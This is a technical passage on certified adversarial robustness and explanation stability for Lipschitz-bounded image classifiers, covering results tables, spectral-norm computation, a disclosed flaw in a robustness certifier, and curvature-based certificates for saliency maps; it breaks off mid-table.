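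The target radius greatly affects accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt twice on ImageNet. The version for radius 36/255 classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly and certified 41.2%. For radius 1, which is about seven times larger, the second version classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4% at that radius.

### Certified accuracy

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for certifying labels against ℓ2 perturbations. The next table gives the certified robust accuracy, in percent, of two recent Lipschitz networks at several ℓ2 radii, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

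| Dataset | Network | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
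| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, with generated images | BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

"Generated images" are synthetic training images from a diffusion model. In the CIFAR comparisons, LipNeXt also has far more parameters (512 million against 68 million), so its lead can't be attributed to its design alone. On CIFAR-10, that lead falls from 5.5 points without perturbation to 1.3 points at the largest radius.

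Without generated training images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose from 61.4% for a Cayley network in 2021 to 70.6% for BRONet in 2025 and 73.2% for LipNeXt in 2026. The choice of layer seems to explain only part of the gain. When Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same architecture with the same loss and generated data, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, although memory limits forced some versions to have fewer layers. Generated data raised the accuracy of LiResNet, an earlier network, from 69.8% to 78.1%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points, so further gains from data will require increasingly large training sets.

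Widening the network also helps. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers, at a width of 2,048, did not help.

The radii are small. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. These certificates therefore do not cover a visible change across the whole image.

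### Layers that break the bound

Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Attention then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are computed from products of tokens, so the input affects both the weights and the values being averaged.

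Three one-number tokens, t, a and −a, show the problem when all weight matrices are set to 1. At t = 0, the three attention weights are equal and the first output is zero. If t rises slightly, the attention weight shifts towards a, and the first output increases at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the Lipschitz constant finite, but the constant could still be too large to certify a useful radius.

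One repair replaces the dot product in self-attention with a negative squared distance, but the resulting Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, a modified vision transformer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalisation and the residual connections. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites other designs, including 1-Lipschitz self-attention and a shift-based vision transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

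Normalisation layers can break the bound even when every weight matrix is orthogonal. They divide activations by a measure of their size, which magnifies differences between small activations. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a whole network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth. The proof uses orthogonal weights and no nonlinear activations, so only normalisation can cause this growth.

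The proof follows two exponentially close input matrices through the network. In the first, the columns are linearly dependent, so they span fewer dimensions than there are columns. The second has a tiny component in a direction missing from the first. Normalisation magnifies this component layer by layer, until the columns of the second matrix point in clearly different directions. The first matrix never gains the missing direction, so the outputs end up far apart. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that added new directions to an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within its existing directions.

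The theorem concerns normalisation that calculates its statistics from the current batch. In deployment, batch normalisation usually divides by fixed values stored during training, which makes it a linear layer. An engineer can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrix and include the result in the product, though dividing by a small stored value can still make the constant large. Layer normalisation cannot be merged this way because it calculates new statistics for each image. Its gain grows without limit as the variation between activations approaches zero.

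### Computing the constant soundly

For layers that aren't exactly orthogonal, the certificate depends on a numerical estimate of the spectral norm. The usual algorithm, power iteration, starts with a random vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by WᵀW, and returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. Since the spectral norm is the largest possible value of this ratio, the estimate approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large.

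Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the current matrix W with WᵀW n times, then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so stopping early gives a radius that is too small but valid. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, the two methods give the following values when power iteration starts from (1, 1).

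| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1), it would return 1 no matter how many steps it ran. Small errors also multiply across layers, so ten layers with the error of the second row, about 2% each, would make the radius 25% too large.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published GloRo code and found that such errors can have severe consequences. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of the vector in power iteration to avoid division by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, this constant exceeds the vector's length and makes the estimated norm much too small.

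To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel, leaving the classifier's function essentially the same. The GloRo code nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a model with a false claim of robustness, and a buyer who checked the claim with the same code would wrongly confirm it.

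They also found that the code certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius, even though a tie means that the image lies on a decision boundary. When the weights were extremely small, rounding reduced the computed L to zero, and the code then certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about how a program behaves. Their code uses Gram iteration, exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and a square-root routine that always rounds up. On an honestly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. The flaws made almost no difference for this network, but they matter if the certificate has to hold against a dishonest supplier.

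The verified program currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. On CIFAR-10, it took 19 hours to compute the constants, and the network achieved 35.95% certified accuracy at radius 0.141. LipNeXt certifies more than twice as many images at that radius, but its result was not computed with a verified program.

### Rounding and input scaling

Even the verified certifier treats the network itself as calculating with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%. If rounding raised the norm of each of 32 layers by that amount, L would be 1.14 instead of 1. Engineers should therefore use higher precision to compute L from the weights exactly as stored in the deployed model, and round the result up.

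The scores also contain rounding errors. Suppose every computed score is within e of its exact value. The computed margin can then be wrong by 2e at the original image and by another 2e at the perturbed one, so the label radius becomes

(margin − 4e) / (√2 L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 and e = 0.005, the radius falls from 0.141 to 0.127. If the numerator is zero or negative, the certifier must return no radius. This rule also covers ties.

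Preprocessing also counts as a layer. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies distances by 4, so a 1-Lipschitz network has constant 4 relative to the original pixels, and a radius of 0.4 after preprocessing corresponds to 0.1 before it. If the channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the bound. Resizing an image by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block doubles the ℓ2 size of any perturbation, while shrinking it by averaging each 2 by 2 block at least halves that size.

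Engineers can test the final constant on the complete pipeline, from raw pixels to scores. They take pairs of images, including some found by an attack, and divide the distance between the scores by the distance between the images. A ratio that exceeds L by more than rounding can explain proves that the constant is wrong, but the test can't confirm the constant, however many pairs pass.

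## What the Lipschitz bound certifies about explanations, and what it does not

The Lipschitz constant L that gives the certified radius for the label also limits how much a saliency map can change. For maps built from output values, this limit shrinks with the perturbation and gives a usable certificate, but for gradient maps it stays the same however small the perturbation is.

### The 2L bound on gradient maps

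A differentiable score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L exactly when its gradient is never longer than L, a standard lemma that appears in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). Write g(x) for the gradient of a score at image x. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖g(x + δ)‖₂ + ‖g(x)‖₂ ≤ 2L.

The bound on the score's change, L‖δ‖₂, shrinks to zero with the perturbation δ, but the bound on the gradient's change is 2L however small δ is. Gradients have length at most L, and any two such vectors are within 2L of each other, so the bound rules out no pair of maps that the network could produce. Taking the absolute value of each gradient entry lowers the bound to √2 L, which is equally uninformative.

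No proof can tighten the 2L bound on gradient change without more information about the network. The function f(x) = −L|x| has Lipschitz constant L, and its gradient jumps from L to −L as x passes zero, so the gradients at two arbitrarily close inputs can differ by 2L.

### A counterexample with two inputs

Consider a classifier with two inputs and one score,

f(x) = 5 + max(x₁, x₂),

which assigns the label "yes" when the score is positive. The larger of two numbers never changes by more than the distance the pair moves, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At the point (1.01, 1.00) the score is 6.01. It would have to fall by 6.01 before the label could change, which gives a label radius of 6.01.

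The gradient at this point is (1, 0), because only the larger input affects the score. The gradient map therefore assigns all the importance to the first input. On the other side of the line x₁ = x₂, the gradient is (0, 1), so the second input receives all the importance. The distance from (1.01, 1.00) to that line is 0.01/√2, or about 0.00707. A perturbation of size 0.0071 can reverse the explanation completely, although the label is safe against perturbations almost 850 times as large. Replacing the 5 with 5,000 would raise the label radius to 5,001.01 but would not make the map any more stable.

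Integrated gradients fails in the same way. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path to (1.01, 1.00) stays on one side of the line, so the attributions are (1.01, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) they are (0, 1.01). The total is the same at both points, but the Lipschitz bound does not usefully limit how the method divides it between the inputs.

MaxMin, the sorting activation common in Lipschitz-bounded networks, computes this kind of maximum. A network with one layer of identity weights, a MaxMin activation and an output layer that keeps the larger value and adds 5 reproduces f. In a deeper network, suppose the score has derivatives u and v with respect to the two outputs of one MaxMin pair. When the inputs to that pair swap order, the gradient passing back through it changes by √2 |u − v| in Euclidean norm, and square orthogonal layers between the pair and the image preserve the norm of this change.

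The gaps between paired MaxMin inputs give a small certificate. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ changes the difference between the two inputs in a pair by at most √2‖δ‖₂, so the pair cannot swap while ‖δ‖₂ is below the gap divided by √2. In a network made only of linear layers and MaxMin, the gradient stays constant until some pair swaps. The smallest gap in the network, divided by √2, is therefore a radius within which the gradient explanation cannot change. For the example above, this radius is 0.00707, and the bound is exact.

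In a real network this radius is tiny. A layer that turns a 218 by 178 image into 16 channels sorts 310,432 pairs. If their gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about 0.000003. A single swap usually changes the map very little, so a user does not need the gradient to stay constant. But L does not limit the combined effect of many swaps.

### Why a network cannot preserve gradients and be smooth everywhere

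Smooth activations would remove the jumps, but they conflict with gradient preservation. If a function on all of ℝᵈ is differentiable everywhere and its gradient has length 1 everywhere, then the function is affine. It has the form w·x + b, so its gradient map is the same for every image. Lê and Tapia-García (2026) prove this in *Sharp regularity results for eikonal equations in Banach spaces* and credit the version for ordinary Euclidean distance to Caffarelli and Crandall (2010).

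The proof uses a sphere of radius r around a point x. Since such a function f has slope 1 everywhere, a path from x can climb at almost that rate until it reaches the sphere, so f equals f(x) + r at some point on the sphere. By the same argument going downhill, f equals f(x) − r at another point. These values differ by 2r and f is 1-Lipschitz, so the two points are at least 2r apart and must be opposite ends of a diameter. Along that diameter, f must rise at a rate of 1, so the diameter points in the direction u of the gradient at x. This direction is the same for every r, so f(x + tu) = f(x) + t for every number t.

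Now take any other point x + h and compare it with two points far away on this line. Because f is 1-Lipschitz,

r − ‖ru − h‖₂ ≤ f(x + h) − f(x) ≤ ‖ru + h‖₂ − r.

As r grows, both outer expressions approach u·h. Hence f(x + h) = f(x) + u·h for every h, and f is affine.

A nonlinear score on the whole space must therefore have either kinks, where the gradient jumps, or places where the gradient is shorter than 1. MaxMin networks have kinks. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that a network is linear if its weight matrices have norm at most 1, its activations act on each value separately and never decrease, and its gradient has length 1 at almost every input. They introduced sorting activations, which avoid this restriction by acting on several values at once.

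The function t ln(exp(x₁/t) + exp(x₂/t)) is a smooth alternative to the maximum, with a sharper bend for smaller t. Its gradient turns gradually from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but at x₁ = x₂ it is (0.5, 0.5). Its length there is only 0.71, which weakens any proof about a normalised map.

The theorem has two exceptions that matter for classifiers. It depends on the Euclidean norm being smooth away from zero, and Lê and Tapia-García construct counterexamples for norms that aren't. When perturbations are measured in ℓ∞, gradients are measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of their entries. The two entries of the smooth maximum's gradient are positive and always sum to 1, so the gradient has ℓ1 norm 1 everywhere even though the function isn't affine.

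The other exception is that the theorem requires the whole space, while pixel values fill only a box. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖₂, is smooth and has a gradient of length 1 on the half-space x₁ > 1, yet it is not affine. *Boundary regularity for the distance functions, and the eikonal equation* (2024) proves that a differentiable function whose gradient has length 1 throughout an open region has a locally Lipschitz gradient there. A network could in principle have all its kinks outside the box of possible images. But a network of linear layers and MaxMin is piecewise linear, so its score would then be affine over the whole box.

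### Certificates for occlusion

Let x_R be the image x with region R covered by a fixed grey patch, and let s be the score of the class in question. The occlusion score is

O_R(x) = s(x) − s(x_R).

A perturbation of size ε to x changes s(x) by at most Lε. It changes the covered image only outside R, and so by at most ε, so s(x_R) also changes by at most Lε. Therefore O_R changes by at most 2Lε. This proof assumes that the patch has a fixed colour. If the program computes the patch from the surrounding image, for instance by blurring, the perturbation changes the patch too, and the proof must include the Lipschitz constant of that computation.

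The Lipschitz bound guarantees the ranking of two regions against perturbations twice as large as separate bounds on their occlusion scores would suggest. Suppose L = 1, covering the "no entry" sign lowers the score by 0.5, and covering the trees lowers it by 0.1. The uncovered score s(x) appears in both occlusion scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference depends only on the two covered images and changes by at most 2ε. Since the gap is 0.4, the sign stays ahead of the trees for every perturbation smaller than 0.2. Letting each occlusion score move separately by 2ε would give a limit of only 0.1. To compute the 0.2 limit, the engineer runs the network once on each covered image and needs no attack or search.

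For the function 5 + max(x₁, x₂), with a covered input set to 0, the occlusion scores are (0.01, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 0.01) at (1.00, 1.01). Each score changes by 0.01, whereas each gradient entry changes by 1, but the order of the two inputs still reverses. The gap of 0.01 between the scores certifies their order only up to a distance of 0.005. Rescaling the display so that the largest score is always 1 would make the occlusion map jump as visibly as the gradient map.

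Occlusion certificates are thus useful for regions that strongly affect the score, but not for single pixels. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing one value from 0 to 1 typically changes a roughly linear score with a gradient of length 1 by only about 0.0026. The bound allows this effect to shift by up to 2ε, which is more than the effect itself once ε exceeds 0.0013.

### Certificates for class activation maps

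Class activation mapping gives a stronger result. Let A(p) be the list of filter activations at position p in the last convolutional layer, and let w be the weights of the class. The map's value at p is w·A(p). Suppose the part of the network that computes all these activations is 1-Lipschitz. A perturbation of size ε then changes the activations at all positions together by at most ε, so the list at any one position changes by no more than that. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

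|w·A(p) at the perturbed image − w·A(p) at the original| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ε.

The same calculation, with squares summed over all positions, shows that the whole map changes by at most ‖w‖₂ε in ℓ2. This bound doesn't depend on the number of positions, because a single limit applies to their combined change. In an occlusion map of n regions, each region's change is bounded separately, and the simple bound on the map's ℓ2 change is 2L√n ε.

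Two positions keep their order as long as ε is smaller than the gap between their values, divided by √2‖w‖₂. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the explanation radius for that ranking is 0.28. As with the label radius, scaling up the weights does not change the explanation radius. To explain why the network chose one class over another, an engineer can replace w with the difference between the two classes' weights, and the same proof applies.

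This certificate does not extend to Grad-CAM, whose weights can jump in a general network because they come from derivatives. The bound also applies to the coarse map before it is enlarged. Copying each value of a 7 by 7 map into a 32 by 32 block, to cover a 224 by 224 image, multiplies the ℓ2 change by 32, although no displayed value changes by more than it did in the coarse map. Gu and colleagues use a method called CORGI to certify class activation maps for networks without a built-in Lipschitz bound.

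### Other explanations that remove features

Occlusion is one of many methods that measure a feature's importance by removing it. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) prove stability results for three groups of these methods: those that remove one feature at a time, SHAP, and RISE. SHAP measures how much the output changes when the feature joins each subset of the other features, and takes a weighted average of those changes. RISE applies random masks and averages the output over the masks that keep the feature visible.

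The proofs for SHAP and RISE resemble the one for occlusion. Each difference in SHAP's weighted average can change by at most 2Lε, and the weights add up to 1, so the average can also change by at most 2Lε. RISE averages single outputs instead of differences, so its bound is Lε. All of these methods replace the removed features with fixed values.

| Map | Largest change in one entry, for a perturbation of size ε |
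|---|---|
| Occlusion of one feature or region | 2Lε |
| SHAP | 2Lε |
| RISE | Lε |
| Class activation map | ‖w‖₂ε, with a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor |
| Gradient map | 2L, however small ε is |

To bound the change in a whole map with d entries, Khan and colleagues multiply the bounds for the removal methods by √d when distances are in ℓ2. For a 224 by 224 colour image and L = 1, the bound on the change in SHAP's whole map is 776ε, which is another reason to explain regions instead of individual values.

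Khan and colleagues state their theorems probabilistically because an ordinary network's worst-case constant is hard to compute. They draw pairs of inputs from the data distribution and keep those no more than r apart. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if its outputs satisfy the bound with constant L for a fraction of at least 1 − α of these pairs. An explainer's "astuteness" is the fraction of these pairs for which the two explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. For SHAP and methods that remove single features, λ = 2√d L in ℓ2. For RISE, λ = √d L, but the theorem requires the Lipschitz bound to hold with certainty.

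High astuteness is not a certificate, because an attacker does not draw images from the data distribution and can look for the rare pairs on which the bound fails. Masked images may also lie outside the distribution. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues assume that the distribution covers masked inputs too. They claim that the theorem for removing single features needs no such assumption, but its argument also compares two masked inputs, and it is hard to see why a bound on ordinary pairs should apply to them. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound avoids both problems, since its L holds for every pair of inputs, masked or not. The probability is then 1, and the theorems become certificates.

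Khan and colleagues trained versions of a four-layer network with strong, weak and no Lipschitz constraints. With the stronger constraint, astuteness reached 1 at smaller λ for all three explainers. They also compared predicted and observed astuteness for four types of classifier on seven datasets. The observed values were always above the predicted minimum, as the theory requires, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 the average difference was between 0.22 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. RISE has the smallest λ in theory but was the least astute of the three explainers in practice, so these worst-case bounds are a poor guide for choosing between explainers.

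Explanation methods that avoid derivatives can also be unstable. LIME, which fits a simple model around an input, has an optional step for tabular data that sorts each feature's values into bins. Khan and colleagues point out that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then receive completely different explanations, however smooth the classifier is.

### The optimal-transport case for 1-Lipschitz gradient maps

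The gradient maps of 1-Lipschitz networks may still be good even without a certificate. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for them, with a theory of what the gradient means and experiments on four datasets.

The theory starts from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total distance. Here the distributions are the images of two classes, and a transport plan pairs images of one class with images of the other. The problem has an equivalent form, which asks for the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest difference between its average scores on the two classes. Serrurier and colleagues train a network on this objective with an added hinge term. If P₊ and P₋ are the two classes and y is 1 or −1, the loss is

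mean of f over P₋ − mean of f over P₊ + λ · mean of max(0, m − y f(x)).

Suppose f is an exact optimum and the plan pairs x with z. The scores of x and z then differ by exactly ‖x − z‖₂, the most a 1-Lipschitz function allows. So f must change at a rate of 1 all along the straight line between them, and its gradient at x must have length 1 and lie along that line.

If the classes are separate and the margin m is less than twice the distance between them, this line also leads to the nearest decision boundary. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, the boundary cannot be closer to x than |f(x)|, and moving that distance along the line reaches it. The label radius is then exact, and the gradient map shows the smallest change that would alter the label. Serrurier and colleagues interpret this change as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the network to choose the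 other class. On photographs of faces, following the gradient well past the boundary visibly opened or closed a mouth.

The argument applies to the gradient at each image separately and does not limit how much the gradient changes between neighbouring images. Even the gradient of an optimal score can jump, as a small example shows. Suppose one class forms a small symmetric cloud around (0, 0), and the other consists of two equal groups at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The optimal transport plan sends each point of the cloud to the nearer group, and the distance to the nearer group is an optimal score. Its gradient is (−1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (0, −1) at (0, 0.01). All the importance moves from one input to the other over a distance of 0.014, although the decision boundary (where the score is 0.5) is about 0.49 away. Both maps are correct, because the nearest example of the other class changes between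 the two points.

### What the experiments measured

Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks with unconstrained ones on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 22 yes-or-no labels from the CelebA face dataset, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. The next table gives results for plain gradient maps. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of randomly chosen parts of the image and the drop in score when uniform noise replaces those parts. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between an image's map and the maps of random neighbours, converted here from the distances in the paper.

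| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, unconstrained | Stability, 1-Lipschitz | Stability, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| CelebA, "moustache" label | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better in every comparison. Their plain gradient maps also had higher fidelity than all five methods tested on the unconstrained networks, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. In another test, each image contained a digit and an uninformative block. For the 1-Lipschitz network, fewer than 1% of the top 5% of pixels fell in the block, compared with 42.5% for an unconstrained network. But a network trained on adversarial images did equally well, so a Lipschitz bound is not the only way to get this benefit.

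The maps also agreed unusually well with human judgments in the ClickMe dataset, which records which parts of ImageNet photographs people consider important. Adjusted for how much people agree with each other, the correlation was 0.54 for the 1-Lipschitz ResNet50 and 0.57 for a larger version, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.44 for one trained specifically to match human choices. But the 1-Lipschitz networks were less accurate on ImageNet, at 67% and 70% against 75% for the unconstrained network, and took three to six times as long to train.

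Despite the improvement, the stability figures are low. A Spearman correlation of 0.40 between the maps of neighbouring images means that random noise reorders much of the ranking. The neighbours came from a ball of radius 0.3, or 0.15 for cats and dogs and ImageNet. With an average of 0.40, many images would fail a required correlation of at least 0.9 within that radius, even without an attacker. An average over random neighbours can miss the worst perturbation, so it cannot give a lower bound on the explanation radius.

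Serrurier and colleagues also conclude that their gradient maps are so close to SmoothGrad that averaging is unnecessary. If so, a certificate for the averaged map would apply almost as well to the plain one. Their figures support this on CelebA, where the two maps have almost the same fidelity (0.244 and 0.248). On ImageNet the ℓ2 distance between the maps is tiny, but fidelity is 0.240 for the plain gradient and 0.001 for SmoothGrad. Two nearly identical maps would not score so differently, so the small distance probably reflects the small scale of the maps' values.

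It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the Lipschitz bound. The unconstrained networks used ReLU, batch normalisation and cross-entropy, while the 1-Lipschitz networks used sorting activations, no batch normalisation and the transport loss. The two networks also made different kinds of errors on the "moustache" label. The 1-Lipschitz network found 86% of moustaches but correctly rejected only 76% of faces without one, while the unconstrained network found 47% and correctly rejected 99%. In the slides *Building explainable and robust neural networks by using Lipschitz constraints*, Serrurier, Béthune and colleagues list further limits, including a tendency to overfit and less convincing counterfactuals when there are many classes.

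*How Good is your Explanation?* tests a different kind of stability: whether explanations stay similar when the network is retrained. It divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. For each image, it compares the map from a network that did not train on the image with the maps from networks that did. One measure, MeGe, is 1/(1 + D), where D is the average distance between maps when both networks are correct. The other, ReCo, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distance between two maps separates cases where both networks are correct from cases where only one is. A high ReCo means that networks that disagree about the label also give different explanations.

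On CIFAR-10, replacing ResNet-18 with a 1-Lipschitz network raised ReCo from 0.15 to 0.81 for gradient maps, from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.52 to 0.84 for RISE. Grad-CAM barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.67, and Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate, but the 1-Lipschitz one had only three convolutional layers, so part of the improvement may come from its small size.

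Saliency maps can be fragile even with a perfect MeGe of 1. If five networks had all learned 5 + max(x₁, x₂), their maps would be identical for every input, but all five maps would change abruptly at the line x₁ = x₂.

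## Certifying gradient maps by bounding curvature

The gradient of 5 + max(x₁, x₂) can jump at the line x₁ = x₂ because a Lipschitz bound on a score limits only the gradient's length. A certificate for gradient maps also needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes from one image to the next. This limit is the curvature constant M, the smallest number for which

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖₂ ≤ M ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair x, x′.

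Either L or M can be finite when the other is not. The function |x| has L = 1 but no finite M, because its slope jumps at zero. The function x² has M = 2, because its slope 2x changes at a steady rate, but it has no finite L. A linear score has M = 0, because its gradient map is the same for every image.

### Certificates for the map's change, angle and ranking

A perturbation of size ε changes the gradient map by at most Mε in ℓ2. Unlike the 2L bound, this one shrinks to zero as the perturbation does. The explanation radius for a tolerance τ is therefore at least τ/M. The sample claim about a "no entry" sign allowed the map to change by 0.14 under perturbations up to size 0.2, so proving it this way requires an M of at most 0.7.

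The same bound limits how far the map can turn. Write g for the gradient at the original image. The gradient at the perturbed image lies in a ball of radius Mε around g. If Mε is smaller than ‖g‖₂, the ball does not contain zero, and the vector in it that makes the largest angle with g just touches the ball's surface. That vector, g and the ball's radius at the point of contact form a right-angled triangle, with ‖g‖₂ as the hypotenuse and Mε opposite the angle. Hence

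angle ≤ arcsin(Mε / ‖g‖₂),

and a tolerance of θ, up to 90 degrees, holds for every ε up to ‖g‖₂ sin θ / M. Once Mε reaches ‖g‖₂, the perturbed gradient could be zero or point the opposite way, and the bound no longer restricts its direction.

For a ranking, let the gap be the difference between the k-th largest absolute entry of g and the next one. The top k entries stay the same if the map changes by less than this gap divided by √2, which is certain while

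ε < gap / (√2 M).

This is the label radius formula with the gap in place of the margin and M in place of L. It again gives much larger radii for regions than for pixels. For a map of length 1 and M = 10, the normally distributed gradient on a 224 by 224 image would keep its top 1,000 entries only up to a radius of about 0.00000006, while the road-sign region that led its nearest rival by 0.3 would stay first up to 0.021.

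Integrated gradients has a similar certificate. A perturbation of size ε moves the image end of the path by ε but not the baseline, so the points on the path move by ε/2 on average and the average gradient changes by at most Mε/2. The method multiplies this average by the difference between image and baseline, which the perturbation also changes, and this adds at most Lε. If no pixel value differs from the baseline by more than 1, the whole map changes by at most (L + M/2)ε.

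M can also certify the label. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the gradient g of the margin over one rival class. A perturbation of size ε can lower this margin by at most ‖g‖₂ε + Mε²/2, where M is now the curvature constant of the margin. Setting this expression equal to the margin gives the radius

(√(‖g‖₂² + 2M · margin) − ‖g‖₂) / M,

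and the smallest value over all rivals is the label radius. With a gradient length of 0.5, M = 10 and a margin of 0.2, the result is 0.156, slightly more than the 0.141 from the Lipschitz formula with L = 1. With a margin of 0.6 it is 0.30, well below the Lipschitz radius of 0.424. Both are valid, so an engineer can use the larger one.

Entesari and colleagues also use the curvature bound M to prove that a perturbation that changes the label must exist, because a steep slope cannot flatten out quickly when the curvature is small. For one six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this narrowed the possible range of the true robust accuracy at radius 36/255 to between 47.16% and 49.74%.

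### Adding up the curvature of the layers

To use these certificates, an engineer has to compute an upper bound on M from the network's weights. Entesari and colleagues do this with a rule for combining two functions. Suppose h applies g first and then f. The Jacobian of a function, written D, is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and M for a function with several outputs is the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian. By the chain rule, Dh(x) = Df(g(x)) Dg(x). Adding and subtracting the same term splits the change in this product into two parts:

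Dh(x) − Dh(x′) = Df(g(x)) [Dg(x) − Dg(x′)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(x′))] Dg(x′).

In the first part, Dg changes by at most M_g times the distance between x and x′, and multiplying by Df magnifies this by at most L_f. In the second, g first stretches the distance by up to L_g, which lets Df change by up to M_f L_g times the original distance. Multiplying by Dg(x′) then adds another factor of L_g. The rule is therefore

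M_h ≤ L_f M_g + M_f L_g².

When both functions are 1-Lipschitz, this becomes M_h ≤ M_f + M_g. The curvature constant of a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore at most the sum of the layers' own constants, which is the main benefit of a Lipschitz-bounded network for gradient maps. Ten 1-Lipschitz layers with a curvature constant of 1 each give a bound of 10. If each layer had a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead, the bound would be 523,776. The gradient could also be up to 1,024 times as long, so a given change in it would affect its angle less. But the angle depends on the ratio of M to the gradient's length, and even with the longest possible gradient, that ratio would be about 512 instead of 10.

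Linear layers add nothing to M because their Jacobian is constant. The curvature comes from the activations, and softplus is the simplest smooth choice. With sharpness β it is

φ(t) = ln(1 + exp(βt)) / β,

which approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope p rises from 0 to 1, and the slope itself changes at a rate of βp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and equals β/4 there. In a layer φ(Wx + b), a perturbation of the layer's input changes each unit's input by at most the length of that unit's row of W times the size of the perturbation. The layer's curvature constant is therefore at most β/4 times the length of the longest row of W, times the spectral norm of W. If W has spectral norm 1, no row is longer than 1, so the layer adds at most β/4.

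The next table gives the corresponding limits for other activations, each following a weight matrix of spectral norm 1.

| Activation | Most that one layer adds to M |
|---|---|
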